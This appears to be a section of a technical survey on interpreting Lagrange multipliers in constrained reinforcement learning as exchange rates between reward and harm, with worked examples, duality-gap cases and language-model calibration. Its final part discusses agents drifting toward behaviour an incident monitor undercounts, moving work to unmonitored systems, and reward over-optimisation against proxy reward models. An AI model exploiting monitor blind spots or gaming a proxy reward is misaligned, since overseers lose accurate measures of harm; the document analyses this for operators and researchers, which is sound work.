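The drift penalty therefore gains weight as λ rises. With β = 0.1, the effective weight on drift is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.2 at λ = 3. A separate term that keeps the model close to its earlier training examples also gains weight relative to reward, because the code divides the rest of the update by 1 + λ. If training converges, λ is the exchange rate between harm and an objective that includes both penalties at their final weights, rather than one that uses the β listed in the settings.

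### Reading the rate from a finished run

The easiest way to read the multiplier is to average its logged values over the end of training, after any initial surge. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions (2025)* uses a multiplier to balance reward against imitation when training robots. The multiplier rises above 1 early on and settles near 0.3, so an average over the whole run would be too high. A neural network sets this multiplier, and each logged value is the network's mean output over a batch. If λ is cycling, the average should cover whole cycles. For example, if λ alternates between 4 and 12, averaging 4, 12 and 4 gives 6.7 rather than the full-cycle average of 8.

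A different average is needed when code divides the main policy update by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues and Dai and colleagues do to stop large multipliers from causing large steps. The update then gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). If λ changes much faster than the policy, the policy responds to the averages of these weights, and the exchange rate is the average weight on cost divided by the average weight on reward. For a λ alternating between 4 and 12, the rate is 6.2. If λ is steady, the division doesn't change the rate.

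Retraining at nearby thresholds measures the exchange rate without relying on λ. In the two-task example, limits of 7 and 9 give 95.5 and 111.5 points, so the rate is 16 points over 2 incidents, or 8 points per incident. The limits have to be far enough apart to overcome noise. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the estimated rate has a standard error of 1.4 with limits of 7 and 9, but 14 with limits of 7.9 and 8.1. Very wide spacing averages different rates. Dividing by the difference between the costs the agents actually reached, instead of the difference between their limits, corrects for agents that slightly miss their limits.

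A third option is to fit a trade-off curve to many runs and take its slope. Spoor and colleagues obtained their curves from a sweep of fixed multipliers. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) sweeps five fixed weights and also four budgets, from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode. A fitted curve uses more data than a single difference, but noise in the measured costs tends to flatten the curve and make the rate look too low.

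A sweep does not always require retraining. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a group of agents once, then varies the multiplier they use to choose actions and records the objective and the cost at each value. This takes much less computation than retraining at each value, but the agents learned to predict reward and cost under the multipliers used in training, so the resulting trade-off curve is probably less reliable far from those values.

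The optimality condition ∇R = λ∇C suggests another method, which needs only the final policy. Someone who can estimate both gradients can regress one on the other:

estimated λ = (∇R · ∇C) / (∇C · ∇C).

At the optimum in the two-task example, ∇R is (8, 8) and ∇C is (1, 1), so the estimate is 8. At the even split, ∇R is (4, 12) and the estimate is also 8, even though the split is not optimal and no single rate exists there. The estimates match only because the gains on both tasks fade at the same speed in this example. The regression should therefore come with a measure of fit, such as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 at the optimum and 0.89 at the even split.

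Sampling noise affects this estimate too, making ∇C · ∇C too large on average and the estimated rate too small. Taking the dot product of ∇C estimates from two separate batches removes this bias from the denominator. In the numerator, ∇R and ∇C should also come from different batches, because their errors may be correlated within a batch.

### Calibrating on a frozen model

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), finds the multiplier λ without changing the language model's weights. It uses λ when choosing among the model's responses.

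To calibrate λ, they take N prompts, sample K responses to each from the frozen model, and score every response for reward and cost. For any λ, they can calculate the average cost under the best policy by giving each response a weight of exp((r − λc)/β). The average cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary search finds the λ at which it equals the threshold. Sampling and scoring, the compute-intensive steps, happen only once.

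In the two-response example, the threshold is 0.1 and the search range is 0 to 8. The first candidate, λ = 4, gives an average cost of 0.047, which is below the threshold, so the answer lies between 0 and 4. The next two candidates, 2 and 3, give costs of 0.27 and 0.12, which are both above the threshold. The cost is 0.076 at 3.5 and 0.095 at 3.25, so after five candidates the answer lies between 3 and 3.25. The exact value is 3.2.

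Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that comes from using a finite sample. Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, costs lie between −C and C, and the search covers λ from 0 to Λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibrated multiplier differs from the true one by at most ε/μ, where

ε = 2C·√(2 ln(2(N + 1)/δ)/N) + C²Λ/(βN) + (C/√K)·(q + q²/2),

q = exp(2(R + ΛC)/β),

and μ is the smallest curvature of the dual function over the search range. (R and C are only limits on the scores in this formula.) The bound requires the true multiplier to lie inside the range, further than ε/μ from either end.

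The bound shows that the error shrinks as N and K grow, but q makes it far too loose to use as a margin of error. With R = C = β = 1 and Λ = 2, keeping the last term below 0.1 would take about 670 billion responses per prompt. The variance formula gives a rough practical estimate, with the error in λ equal to β/E[Var(c)] times the error in the average cost. In the two-response example at a threshold of 0.1, this factor is 11, so misjudging the average cost by 0.01 shifts λ by about 0.11.

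Chittepu and colleagues also suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using a high value from the resulting range of multipliers, in case the prompts differ from those the model will face in use. This is a sensible safety precaution, but someone who only wants to know the exchange rate should take the middle of the range and report its spread.

LARA was tested on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the main test, the model generates several responses to a prompt and the system picks the one with the highest r − λc. For Llama, the calibrated multiplier was 0.6. With multipliers below the calibrated value, both models exceeded the cost limit. Larger multipliers kept them within the limit but made their answers less helpful. A test with Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

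Calibration assumes exponential reweighting, which differs slightly from picking the best of several responses, so this agreement is reassuring. Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated λ as only a principled heuristic for methods that choose one token at a time. Whichever method is used, the rate of 0.6 is specific to one threshold, β, frozen model and pair of scoring models.

### Runs that have not settled and multipliers that hit a bound

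The constrained quantity can appear to settle long before λ does. *Adaptive Shot Allocation for Recursive QAOA via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to use fewer measurements, called shots, in a quantum optimisation algorithm while maintaining a success rate of 95 per cent. The success rate stays near its target throughout training, yet λ climbs steadily from 2.0 to about 3.1. A small shortfall that persists over many updates can cause this climb. If λ had not levelled off by the end, neither 3.1 nor the average of the values during the climb is the exchange rate.

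Du and colleagues report that λ rises and then falls during their 20 training steps, as the cost crosses the threshold. With only one rise and one fall, 20 steps are too few for a reliable average of λ.

One of Spoor and colleagues' experiments is further from settling. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, their PID-controlled agents still had an average cost of 27 at the end of training. The integral constant was only 0.0001. If the code updated λ once per epoch, it made 1,750 updates, and a constant excess of 17 would have raised λ from its starting value of 1 to about 4. Their sweep suggests that meeting the limit required a multiplier of 4.67.

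An unfinished run can still contain a valid exchange rate for a different threshold. By Everett's result, if the policy has fully adapted to the current λ, then λ is a correct multiplier for a limit equal to the cost the policy incurs. When the two-task agent has λ = 6 and causes 10 incidents, 6 is the right rate for a limit of 10. At the two ends of the cycle, λ = 4 is the right rate for a limit of 12 incidents, and λ = 12 is the right rate for a limit of 4. The λ and the cost must come from the same round, because the log may list a policy's cost beside the new λ calculated from that cost instead of the λ the policy adapted to.

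A bound on λ calls for the same correction. Programmers often impose one as a safeguard, and some developers cap λ to limit what they will give up for safety. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. If the two-task agent had a maximum of 5, λ would stop there and the agent would cause 11 incidents despite its limit of 8. The logged 5 would be the exchange rate at 11 incidents but only a lower bound on the rate at 8 incidents, and the log would not show how much higher that rate was.

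The lower limit on a multiplier can also mislead. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits a vehicle's average power and keeps λ between a minimum and a maximum, storing its logarithm so that it stays positive. If such a multiplier is at its minimum while the vehicle uses less power than its budget allows, the exchange rate is zero, even though the recorded λ is positive.

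### Rescaled rewards and costs

Policy updates usually use advantages, which estimate how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour. Many programs standardise advantages by subtracting their mean within each batch and dividing by their standard deviation. The division can change the exchange rate, though subtracting the mean does not. If the program multiplies reward by a and cost by b before combining them, the policy stops changing where a∇R = λb∇C, so the exchange rate is λb/a.

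| What the program does before updating the policy | Exchange rate at rest |
|---|---|
| Subtracts λ times cost from reward, with no rescaling | λ |
| Divides reward advantages by σᵣ and cost advantages by σ꜀ | λσᵣ/σ꜀ |
| Divides only reward advantages by σᵣ | λσᵣ |
| Combines reward and cost, then standardises the result | λ |
| Multiplies the cost gradient by a factor b | λb |

If the standard deviation is 10 for reward advantages and 0.5 for cost advantages, a logged multiplier of 0.4 means an exchange rate of 8 units of reward per unit of cost. Both standard deviations change during training, so the conversion requires their values from the period over which λ is averaged. Programs often don't save these values.

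The gradient rescaling in Spoor and colleagues' experiments, which Stooke and colleagues devised, is a special case of the last row, with b equal to the ratio of the gradients' lengths, |∇R|/|∇C|. If the program measures the lengths exactly, λ itself contains no information about the rate. At rest, ∇R = λb∇C, and taking lengths on both sides gives

|∇R| = λb|∇C| = λ|∇R|,

so λ must be 1 whenever ∇R is not zero. In the two-task example, b is 8 at a limit of 8 incidents and 2 at a limit of 14, while λ is 1 at both. Stooke and colleagues say only that the rescaling "encourages" a multiplier of 1, and they value it because the same settings then work for rewards on different scales.

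In practice λ need not be 1, as Spoor and colleagues' widely varying multipliers show. With exact gradients, their sweep could not have traced a curve, because any fixed λ below 1 would have pushed the agent towards its unconstrained optimum and any λ above 1 towards the lowest possible cost. The sweep probably worked because programs estimate gradients from batches of experience, so the gradients' lengths include sampling noise. Spoor and colleagues also smoothed the ratio over time. The product λb still approximates the exchange rate, provided b is the ratio the program actually used.

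### Including or excluding the drift penalty

Two people can read the same language model training run correctly and report different exchange rates because they have different objectives in mind. In the two-response example at a threshold of 0.1, λ is 3.2, of which 1 comes from reward and 2.2 from a smaller drift penalty.

The appropriate number depends on why the developer penalises drift. If the penalty protects something valuable, such as fluent language, 3.2 is the full value of the extra allowance. If it only keeps training stable, users gain 1 unit of reward per unit of harm, and quoting 3.2 exaggerates how much they lose because of the limit. Retraining at nearby thresholds can give either figure, depending on whether the comparison includes the drift penalty. Averaging the logged multiplier or calibrating with LARA gives only 3.2.

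### Comparisons with measured slopes

Researchers seldom check whether a learned multiplier matches the trade-off it is supposed to measure, and no published study appears to compare logged multipliers with slopes measured by retraining. The closest test is in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026), which uses a small, simple production problem whose shadow price can be calculated exactly. The learned multiplier was about 1.40, 17 per cent above the true shadow price of 1.20.

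Two other studies tested related predictions, but neither showed that λ equals the reward gained by loosening the limit. Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards in a navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without their rescaling, the multipliers should differ by the same factors, and they roughly did, although the largest was still rising when training ended. Chittepu and colleagues confirmed that their calibrated λ lies where the measured cost crosses the threshold.

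Spoor and colleagues' results allow a partial comparison on the Goal task. Raising the cost limit from 10 to 25 increased the average return of agents trained with the ordinary primal-dual loop from 6.62 to 22.83, and their average cost from 9.06 to 25.52. They therefore gained about 1.0 unit of return per unit of cost, with a standard error of roughly 0.1 based on the spread between seeds. The multipliers estimated from the sweep were 4.67 at the stricter limit and 2.31 at the looser one, so treating them as exchange rates would overstate the measured slope by a factor of two to five. The multipliers and the slope would agree if the average ratio of gradient lengths were between about 0.2 and 0.4, but the paper doesn't report that ratio. Measuring the slope this precisely took only 20 training runs, so a proper test would mainly require researchers to save the scaling factors along with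 λ.

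## When no fixed weight reproduces the constrained solution

An operator who finds a multiplier of 8 in the two-task example can drop the cap, subtract 8 points per incident from the agent's score and get the same behaviour. In other problems this substitution fails. The multiplier still gives the correct exchange rate for small changes in the threshold, but a system that maximises R − λC behaves nothing like the capped one, or has many equally good options, most of which exceed the cap.

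### A correct multiplier that fails as a weight

Ramirez and colleagues adapt a small example from Degrave and Korshunova: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. As a maximisation problem, with a constant added so that the objective starts at zero, this is

R = 1 − cos x and C = sin x, with τ = ε.

R and C both rise with x, so the best choice is the largest x that the cap allows. At that point sin x = τ and cos x = √(1 − τ²), which gives

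V(τ) = 1 − √(1 − τ²) and λ = dV/dτ = τ/√(1 − τ²).

At τ = 0.6, the objective is 0.2 and the multiplier is 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.61 adds 0.0076 to the objective, or 0.76 per unit, so the multiplier is a correct exchange rate.

Suppose a designer removes the cap and maximises R − wC. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the maximum is at x = π/2, where the cost is 1, for every weight below 1, and at x = 0, where the cost is 0, for every weight above 1. The two endpoints tie at a weight of exactly 1, so no weight produces a cost of 0.6. With w = 0.75, the net score is 0.25 at π/2, 0 at x = 0 and −0.25 at the constrained solution, which is the lowest score in the range. The gradients of R and λC match there, as the optimality conditions require, but gradients match at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

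| Threshold | Multiplier | Cost under the cap | Cost with the multiplier as a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 3.43 | 0.96 | 0 |

In this problem the exchange rate rises as the cap loosens, because each unit of allowance makes the next one more valuable. Strict caps therefore have small multipliers. If a designer used these multipliers as fixed weights, the weights from strict caps would let the constrained quantity reach its maximum, and the weights from loose caps would reduce it to zero.

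The multiplier can also be a poor guide to larger changes. The gain from loosening a cap is guaranteed to be at most λ times the change only when the duality gap is zero. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 increases the objective by 0.8, although λ times the change is only 0.3. At a threshold of 0.28, the multiplier is only 0.29, yet removing the cap would raise the objective from 0.04 to 1. A small multiplier therefore doesn't show that the cap has little effect on the objective.

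### The points that weights can reach

Suppose we plot every available choice as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its objective on the vertical axis. Choices with the same value of R − wC lie on a straight line of slope w. Maximising R − wC means sliding that line upwards as far as it can go while still touching a point. The points it touches there lie on the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never passes below the trade-off curve. A string stretched tightly over the top of the trade-off curve has the same shape. Ramirez and colleagues minimise instead of maximising, so they describe the mirror image, the convex envelope.

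A fixed weight can reach a point on the trade-off curve only if the envelope touches the curve there. In the cosine example, the curve is a quarter circle that lies below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). That line is the envelope, and it touches the curve only at the two ends. Its slope is 1, so the solution jumps from one end to the other at a weight of 1.

Minimizing the dual function over λ gives the height of the envelope. At τ = 0.6 the dual function is max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.6λ, which has a minimum of 0.6 at λ = 1. The constrained optimum is 0.2, so the duality gap is 0.4. Either 0.75, the slope of the curve at the threshold, or 1, the slope of the envelope above it, could therefore be called "the multiplier", but only 0.75 is the marginal exchange rate.

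Sweeping through fixed weights is a common way to draw a trade-off curve, but here it would return only the two endpoints. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for a sag in advance requires knowing the curve around the threshold, which means solving the constrained problem first.

A sweep can also miss its target when a suitable weight exists. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required it to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 weights they tried came close enough. A weight of 1 gave 54 per cent, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75 per cent with only 74 per cent accuracy. The primal-dual loop reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, at 84 per cent accuracy, and its multiplier settled at 1.83. They accept that a finer sweep might have succeeded. It probably would have near 1.83, because the ordinary loop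 converged there, whereas it does not converge in the cosine example.

### Damped updates and the augmented Lagrangian

The ordinary primal-dual loop fails in the cosine example because its two steps work against each other. If x is slightly above the solution while λ = 0.75, R − λC increases with x, so the first step moves x further from the solution. Ramirez and colleagues found that x either circled the solution or stopped at an endpoint.

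Updating λ with the proportional and integral terms of a PID controller led to the constrained solution at every threshold tested, from 0.1 to 0.8, starting from x = 0.5 and λ = 0. The multiplier also converged to τ/√(1 − τ²), so a developer could read the correct local exchange rate from the run.

The spring equation from the previous section shows how much damping the method needs. Let u be the small distance between x and the solution, and suppose x moves at a speed equal to the gradient of R − λC. Near the solution,

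u″ + [K_P(1 − τ²) − 1/√(1 − τ²)]u′ + K_I(1 − τ²)u = 0.

Without a proportional term the friction is negative, so every swing is larger than the last. The friction becomes positive when K_P exceeds 1/(1 − τ²)^(3/2), which is also the rate at which the multiplier rises with the threshold. That rate is 1.95 at τ = 0.6 and 4.6 at τ = 0.8. Ramirez and colleagues used a constant equivalent to 12, which by this calculation would be enough for thresholds up to about 0.9. The two-task example converged without a proportional term because its multiplier falls as the threshold rises.

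The augmented Lagrangian method achieves the same thing by adding a quadratic penalty for missing the threshold:

R − λ(C − τ) − (ρ/2)(C − τ)².

Ramirez and colleagues note that the damped updates are equivalent to this method. At τ = 0.6, the constrained solution becomes a local peak once ρ exceeds 1.95. The quadratic term and its slope are both zero at the threshold, so the multiplier is still 0.75. But the peak may not be the highest. With ρ = 4, the value at x = π/2 is 0.38, compared with 0.2 at the solution, and ρ has to exceed 6.25 before the solution has the highest value.

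In the augmented Lagrangian, each additional unit of cost has weight λ + ρ(C − τ). This weight keeps x at the solution if it rises quickly enough with the cost, even though no constant weight can.

### Choosing between policies at random

Trade-off curves can also have gaps because there are few policies to choose from. Removing the moderate policy from the earlier three-policy example leaves a careful policy with a cost of 0 and a reward of 10, and a reckless policy with a cost of 1 and a reward of 20. If the average cost is limited to 0.5, an operator who tosses a coin before each run to choose between them earns an average reward of 15. Raising the limit by 0.1 allows another 10 per cent of runs to be reckless and adds 1 unit of average reward, so the exchange rate is 10 at every limit below 1.

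At a fixed weight of 10, both policies have a net score of 10, and so does every mixture of them. An optimiser could therefore return either the coin toss or the reckless policy, although the reckless policy breaks the limit. At a weight of 9.99 it always returns the reckless policy, and at 10.01 it always returns the careful one. The weight of 10 is correct and the duality gap is zero, but only the limit determines how to mix the policies.

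If the operator cannot mix policies, they can earn at most 10, by always using the careful one. The minimum of the dual function is still 15, because a mixture never has a higher Lagrangian than the better of its parts. The duality gap is therefore 5. The best achievable value stays at 10 for every limit below 1 and jumps to 20 at 1. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 gains nothing, even though the multiplier that minimises the dual function is 10.

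Mixing would change the cosine example too. An operator who used x = π/2 in 60 per cent of runs and x = 0 in the rest would have an average cost of 0.6 and an average objective of 0.6, three times as high as with a single x. The exchange rate would be 1 instead of 0.75. So the value of loosening the cap can depend on whether the operator is willing to randomise.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the phrase "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that the right multiplier reduces a constrained Markov decision process (MDP) to an ordinary one. With a fixed weight, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The constrained problem may have no deterministic solution, so a solver given the right weight can return a policy that does not solve the constrained problem.

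The primal-dual loop has the same difficulty. In the two-policy example, a loop with small steps brings λ close to 10 and then alternates between careful and reckless, so the policy is correct only when averaged over many rounds. In the blog post's simulation of a similar problem with one state and two actions, only the variable that changes more slowly converges. Updating λ slowly, as most papers do, gives the right multiplier while the policy swings between extremes, and updating the policy slowly gives the right mixture but leaves λ fluctuating. A developer may therefore have to choose between a readable exchange rate and a usable policy.

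With finitely many states and n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, a result the blog post takes from Altman's book. Even with so little randomness, organisations may find it hard to defend a system that uses chance to decide how to treat a customer or a pedestrian. Fixing the random seed makes the decision reproducible but no easier to justify. Allowing only deterministic policies can greatly reduce the return, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

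### Zero duality gap in constrained reinforcement learning

The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues implies that varying the weights traces the same trade-off curve as varying the thresholds. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, Slater's condition, and an operator who can use any policy, including randomized ones.

The gap of 5 without mixing shows that this freedom is essential, and a neural network lacks it. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of e. Paternain and colleagues show that the minimum of the network's dual function then falls short of the true constrained optimum by at most e times some factor. The factor is larger when the multipliers are large and when distant rewards count for more, which gives small errors in each action more time to add up.

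In a test of this, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding, with 99 per cent probability, an unsafe bridge on the shortest route. With exact solutions to each fixed-weight problem, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap grew when the agent had to treat neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful route.

Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use don't meet the condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A robot with such a policy can steer to the left or right of an obstacle, but it can't choose each side half the time. If the best plan requires that mixture, the gap may be large.

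### A policy that no multiplier identifies

A zero duality gap guarantees that some multiplier gives the right value of the objective, but not that it leads to the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three locations. An agent at the base must move to one of two regions, and from either region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

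Here each constraint sets a minimum, so its multiplier is the reward for time spent in that region. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best by spending half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent does best by always staying in the corresponding region. If both are exactly 1, every location is worth the same and every policy is optimal, including ones that never visit one of the regions.

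The multipliers of 1 are exact exchange rates. Requiring one more percentage point of time in either region takes one percentage point from the base, even for large changes. But the multipliers are useless as weights because they make all policies equally good.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers part of what the agent observes. They train one policy to maximise the weighted reward for whatever multipliers it receives. After training, they keep updating the multipliers while the agent operates, raising a region's multiplier when the agent has spent too little time there and lowering it when the agent has spent more than enough. Each multiplier therefore tracks how far the agent has fallen behind, and the policy changes the agent's behaviour when the shortfall becomes large.

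The agent then provably meets every constraint in the long run with probability one, and its expected average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In the three-location example, the agent alternated between always staying in a region and always leaving it. The overall average met the requirement, although no single 10-step stretch did. Ordinary primal-dual training showed the same switching with a longer delay. In one cycle, the multiplier passed 1 about 8,000 stretches before the policy changed, because the policy had to relearn its behaviour each time.

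The multipliers in such a system control its behaviour, and their size may have little to do with an exchange rate. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also trained an agent to divide its time among four regions, with minimum shares of 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. All 100 test runs met the requirements, and the regions with more demanding requirements had higher average multipliers. But all four exchange rates were zero, because the agent had no objective besides the constraints and so could not have gained anything from relaxing them.

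### Problems with a unique best choice

Similar swings occur in supervised learning. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a classifier under several fairness constraints. After its accuracy had settled, the classifier violated each constraint but one in 30 to 45 per cent of iterations, and violated at least one constraint in 85 per cent. The standard guarantee for such problems covers only a model chosen at random from all those produced during training, so relying on it would require storing them all.

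Elenter and colleagues give conditions under which one model is enough. Most importantly, the objective must be strongly convex in the model's predictions, so that each set of multipliers has only one best set of predictions. A sufficiently flexible network has to come close to those predictions. At the optimal multipliers, the gap between its losses and those of the ideal solution then shrinks roughly with the square root of the network's approximation error. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally satisfy strong convexity. Return is a weighted sum of occupation shares, so two policies that tie at a given weight also tie with all their mixtures.

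A drift penalty breaks these ties. Suppose the operator in the two-policy example subtracts β times the KL divergence from an even mixture of the careful and reckless policies. At a fixed weight of 10, the even mixture is then the only best plan, and the average cost is 0.5. The weight still has to be accurate. Raising the weight by 1 per cent, to 10.1, lowers the average cost only to 0.475 when β = 1, but to 0.27 when β = 0.1. A fixed weight can also reproduce the capped policy in the language-model problem, if the model can represent that policy and training finds it.

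### Global rates, local rates and no rate

The multiplier is a global exchange rate when the duality gap is zero and λ minimises the dual function. It then bounds the effect of any change in the threshold, even if using it as a weight does not reproduce the constrained solution. If the trade-off curve has a slope at the threshold but lies below its envelope there, that slope is only a local rate. If the curve jumps at the threshold, there is no finite rate. The two-policy example without mixing has such a jump at a threshold of 1, where loosening the threshold gains no reward and the slightest tightening loses 10 units.

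| Problem and threshold | Gain per unit of extra allowance | Valid as a bound on large changes | Result of using it as a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, 8 | 8 | Yes | Same behaviour |
| Two policies with mixing, 0.5 | 10 | Yes | Any mixture |
| Three locations, one third each | 1 | Yes | Any policy |
| Cosine example, 0.6 | 0.75 | No | Cost of 1 |
| Two policies without mixing, 0.5 | 0 | No | Always reckless |

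A developer can test whether a multiplier is global by removing the cap, fixing the weight at λ and training again from several starting points. If R − λ(C − τ) ends above V(τ) in any run, the multiplier is at best a local rate. In the cosine example, a run that starts just below the solution ends at x = 0 with a value of 0.45, and one that starts just above it ends at π/2 with a value of 0.7. Both exceed the constrained optimum of 0.2. The test assumes that the capped system had reached its optimum. Otherwise, a better run may only mean that the capped system's training was incomplete. If no run exceeds V(τ), the multiplier may be global, or the runs may have missed a better policy far from their starting points.

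## Exchange rates between imperfect measures

Even a multiplier that is global, stable and correctly read from the logs may be only a rate between two measurements. The optimiser uses the incidents a monitor counts and the points a scoring system awards, so λ is the number of points awarded per incident counted. The operator usually wants to know how much real benefit is lost for each real incident prevented. That rate can be smaller or larger than λ, or negative.

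### Correcting the multiplier

Let G(τ) be the true objective and H(τ) the true harm that the optimised system produces under threshold τ. Neither has to appear anywhere in the training code. When the threshold rises slightly, both change, and

true rate = (dG/dτ) / (dH/dτ).

While the constraint is active, the measured cost rises by exactly as much as the threshold, and the measured objective rises by λ times as much. The same rate is therefore λ times a correction:

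true rate = λ · (dG/dR) / (dH/dC).

Here dG/dR is the true benefit per extra unit of the measured objective as the threshold moves, and dH/dC is the true harm per extra unit of measured cost.

If a monitor misses half of all incidents, wherever they happen, dH/dC is 2 and the true rate is half of λ. This error amounts to a change of units, so the agent still earns as much as possible for the true harm it causes, and the operator can compensate by halving the threshold. Errors that vary across behaviours do more damage, because the optimiser moves towards whatever the monitor undercounts.

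### Missed incidents

Suppose the monitor in the two-task example counts every incident on task A but only half of those on task B. Let x and y still be the counted incidents, with the same payoffs as before. Under a cap of 8 the agent again chooses x = 2 and y = 6 and earns 104 points. But every counted incident on task B now comes with an uncounted one, so true harm is x + 2y = 14.

If the operator raises the allowance slightly, the agent divides the increase equally between the tasks. Each extra counted incident therefore adds half a true incident on A and one on B, so dH/dC is 1.5. The multiplier is 8 points per counted incident, so the true rate is 8/1.5, or about 5.3 points per true incident.

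That 5.3 is an average of two different rates. A true incident earns 8 points at the margin on task A and 4 on task B. Because this agent optimised against the wrong count, it matters how it uses a small extra allowance, which it wouldn't if the agent had optimised against the right one. An operator who reserved the extra allowance for task A would gain 8 points per true incident.

If the operator knew about the missed incidents, they could count incidents on task B double and cap x + 2y at 14. The marginal gains per true incident are then 12 − 2x on A and (20 − 2y)/2 on B. Both equal 4.8 at x = 3.6 and y = 5.2.

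| | Cap of 8 on counted incidents | Cap of 14 on true incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Counted incidents on A | 2 | 3.6 |
| Counted incidents on B | 6 | 5.2 |
| Total counted | 8 | 8.8 |
| Total true | 14 | 14 |
| Points | 104 | 107.2 |
| Points per extra true incident | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Using the correct exchange rate yields 3.2 more points for the same harm. An operator who looked only at the monitor would see incidents rise from 8 to 8.8 and might conclude that the better plan was more dangerous.

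Inspectors can find the true rate by auditing the agent at more than one cap. Suppose they check it thoroughly at a cap of 8 and find 14 incidents where the monitor counted 8. Dividing λ by 14/8 gives 4.6 points per true incident, which is too low because 14/8 is the average number of true incidents per counted incident, and the rate depends on how many true incidents each additional counted incident adds. At caps of 7 and 9, inspectors would find 12.5 and 15.5 true incidents. The agent earns 16 more points at a cap of 9 than at 7, with 3 more true incidents, so the correct rate is 16/3, or about 5.3 points per true incident.

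Mismeasurement can also break the rule that the exchange rate falls as a cap loosens. When the cap is below 4, the agent uses its whole allowance on task B, where each counted incident represents two true ones. The multiplier is 12 both just below and just above a cap of 4, but the true rate jumps from 6 to 8 because half of any extra allowance above 4 goes to task A. Because the measured trade-off curve is concave but the true one isn't, the bound on the effect of large changes holds for counted incidents but can fail for true ones.

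Tightening a cap could even increase true harm. If a strict cap on recorded incidents leads an agent to move its work from a monitored system to an unmonitored one, dH/dτ is negative. Loosening the cap would then raise the score and reduce harm, but λ would still be positive and could be mistaken for the score given up for safety.

### Reward over-optimisation

The objective can be mismeasured too. Goodhart's law states, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), this modern wording goes back to Hoskin in 1996, though the British economist Charles Goodhart published many of the key ideas in 1975 and Campbell had some of them in 1969.

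A reward model's score, or proxy reward, is an imperfect measure that training uses as a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

Gao and his co-authors made the first systematic measurements, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

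They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold scores followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The proxy's own score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

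One of the prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, at 0.23. Among 100, the highest was a response about a tornado, at 0.90. The gold model scored the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and the response with the highest proxy score among 30,000 had a higher gold score than the sponge.

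To see the effect on the multiplier, suppose the constraint limits KL divergence to K. The divergence is measured exactly, so the only error is in the objective. Gao and colleagues show their coefficients only in graphs, so the numbers here are invented. Let the proxy score be 1.2√K and the gold score √K − K/4, which has the best-of-n shape. The multiplier is the slope of the proxy score, 0.6/√K, and the true rate is the slope of the gold score, 1/(2√K) − 1/4.

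| KL limit | Proxy score | Gold score | Multiplier | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2.25 | 1.8 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 6.25 | 3.0 | 0.94 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.08 |

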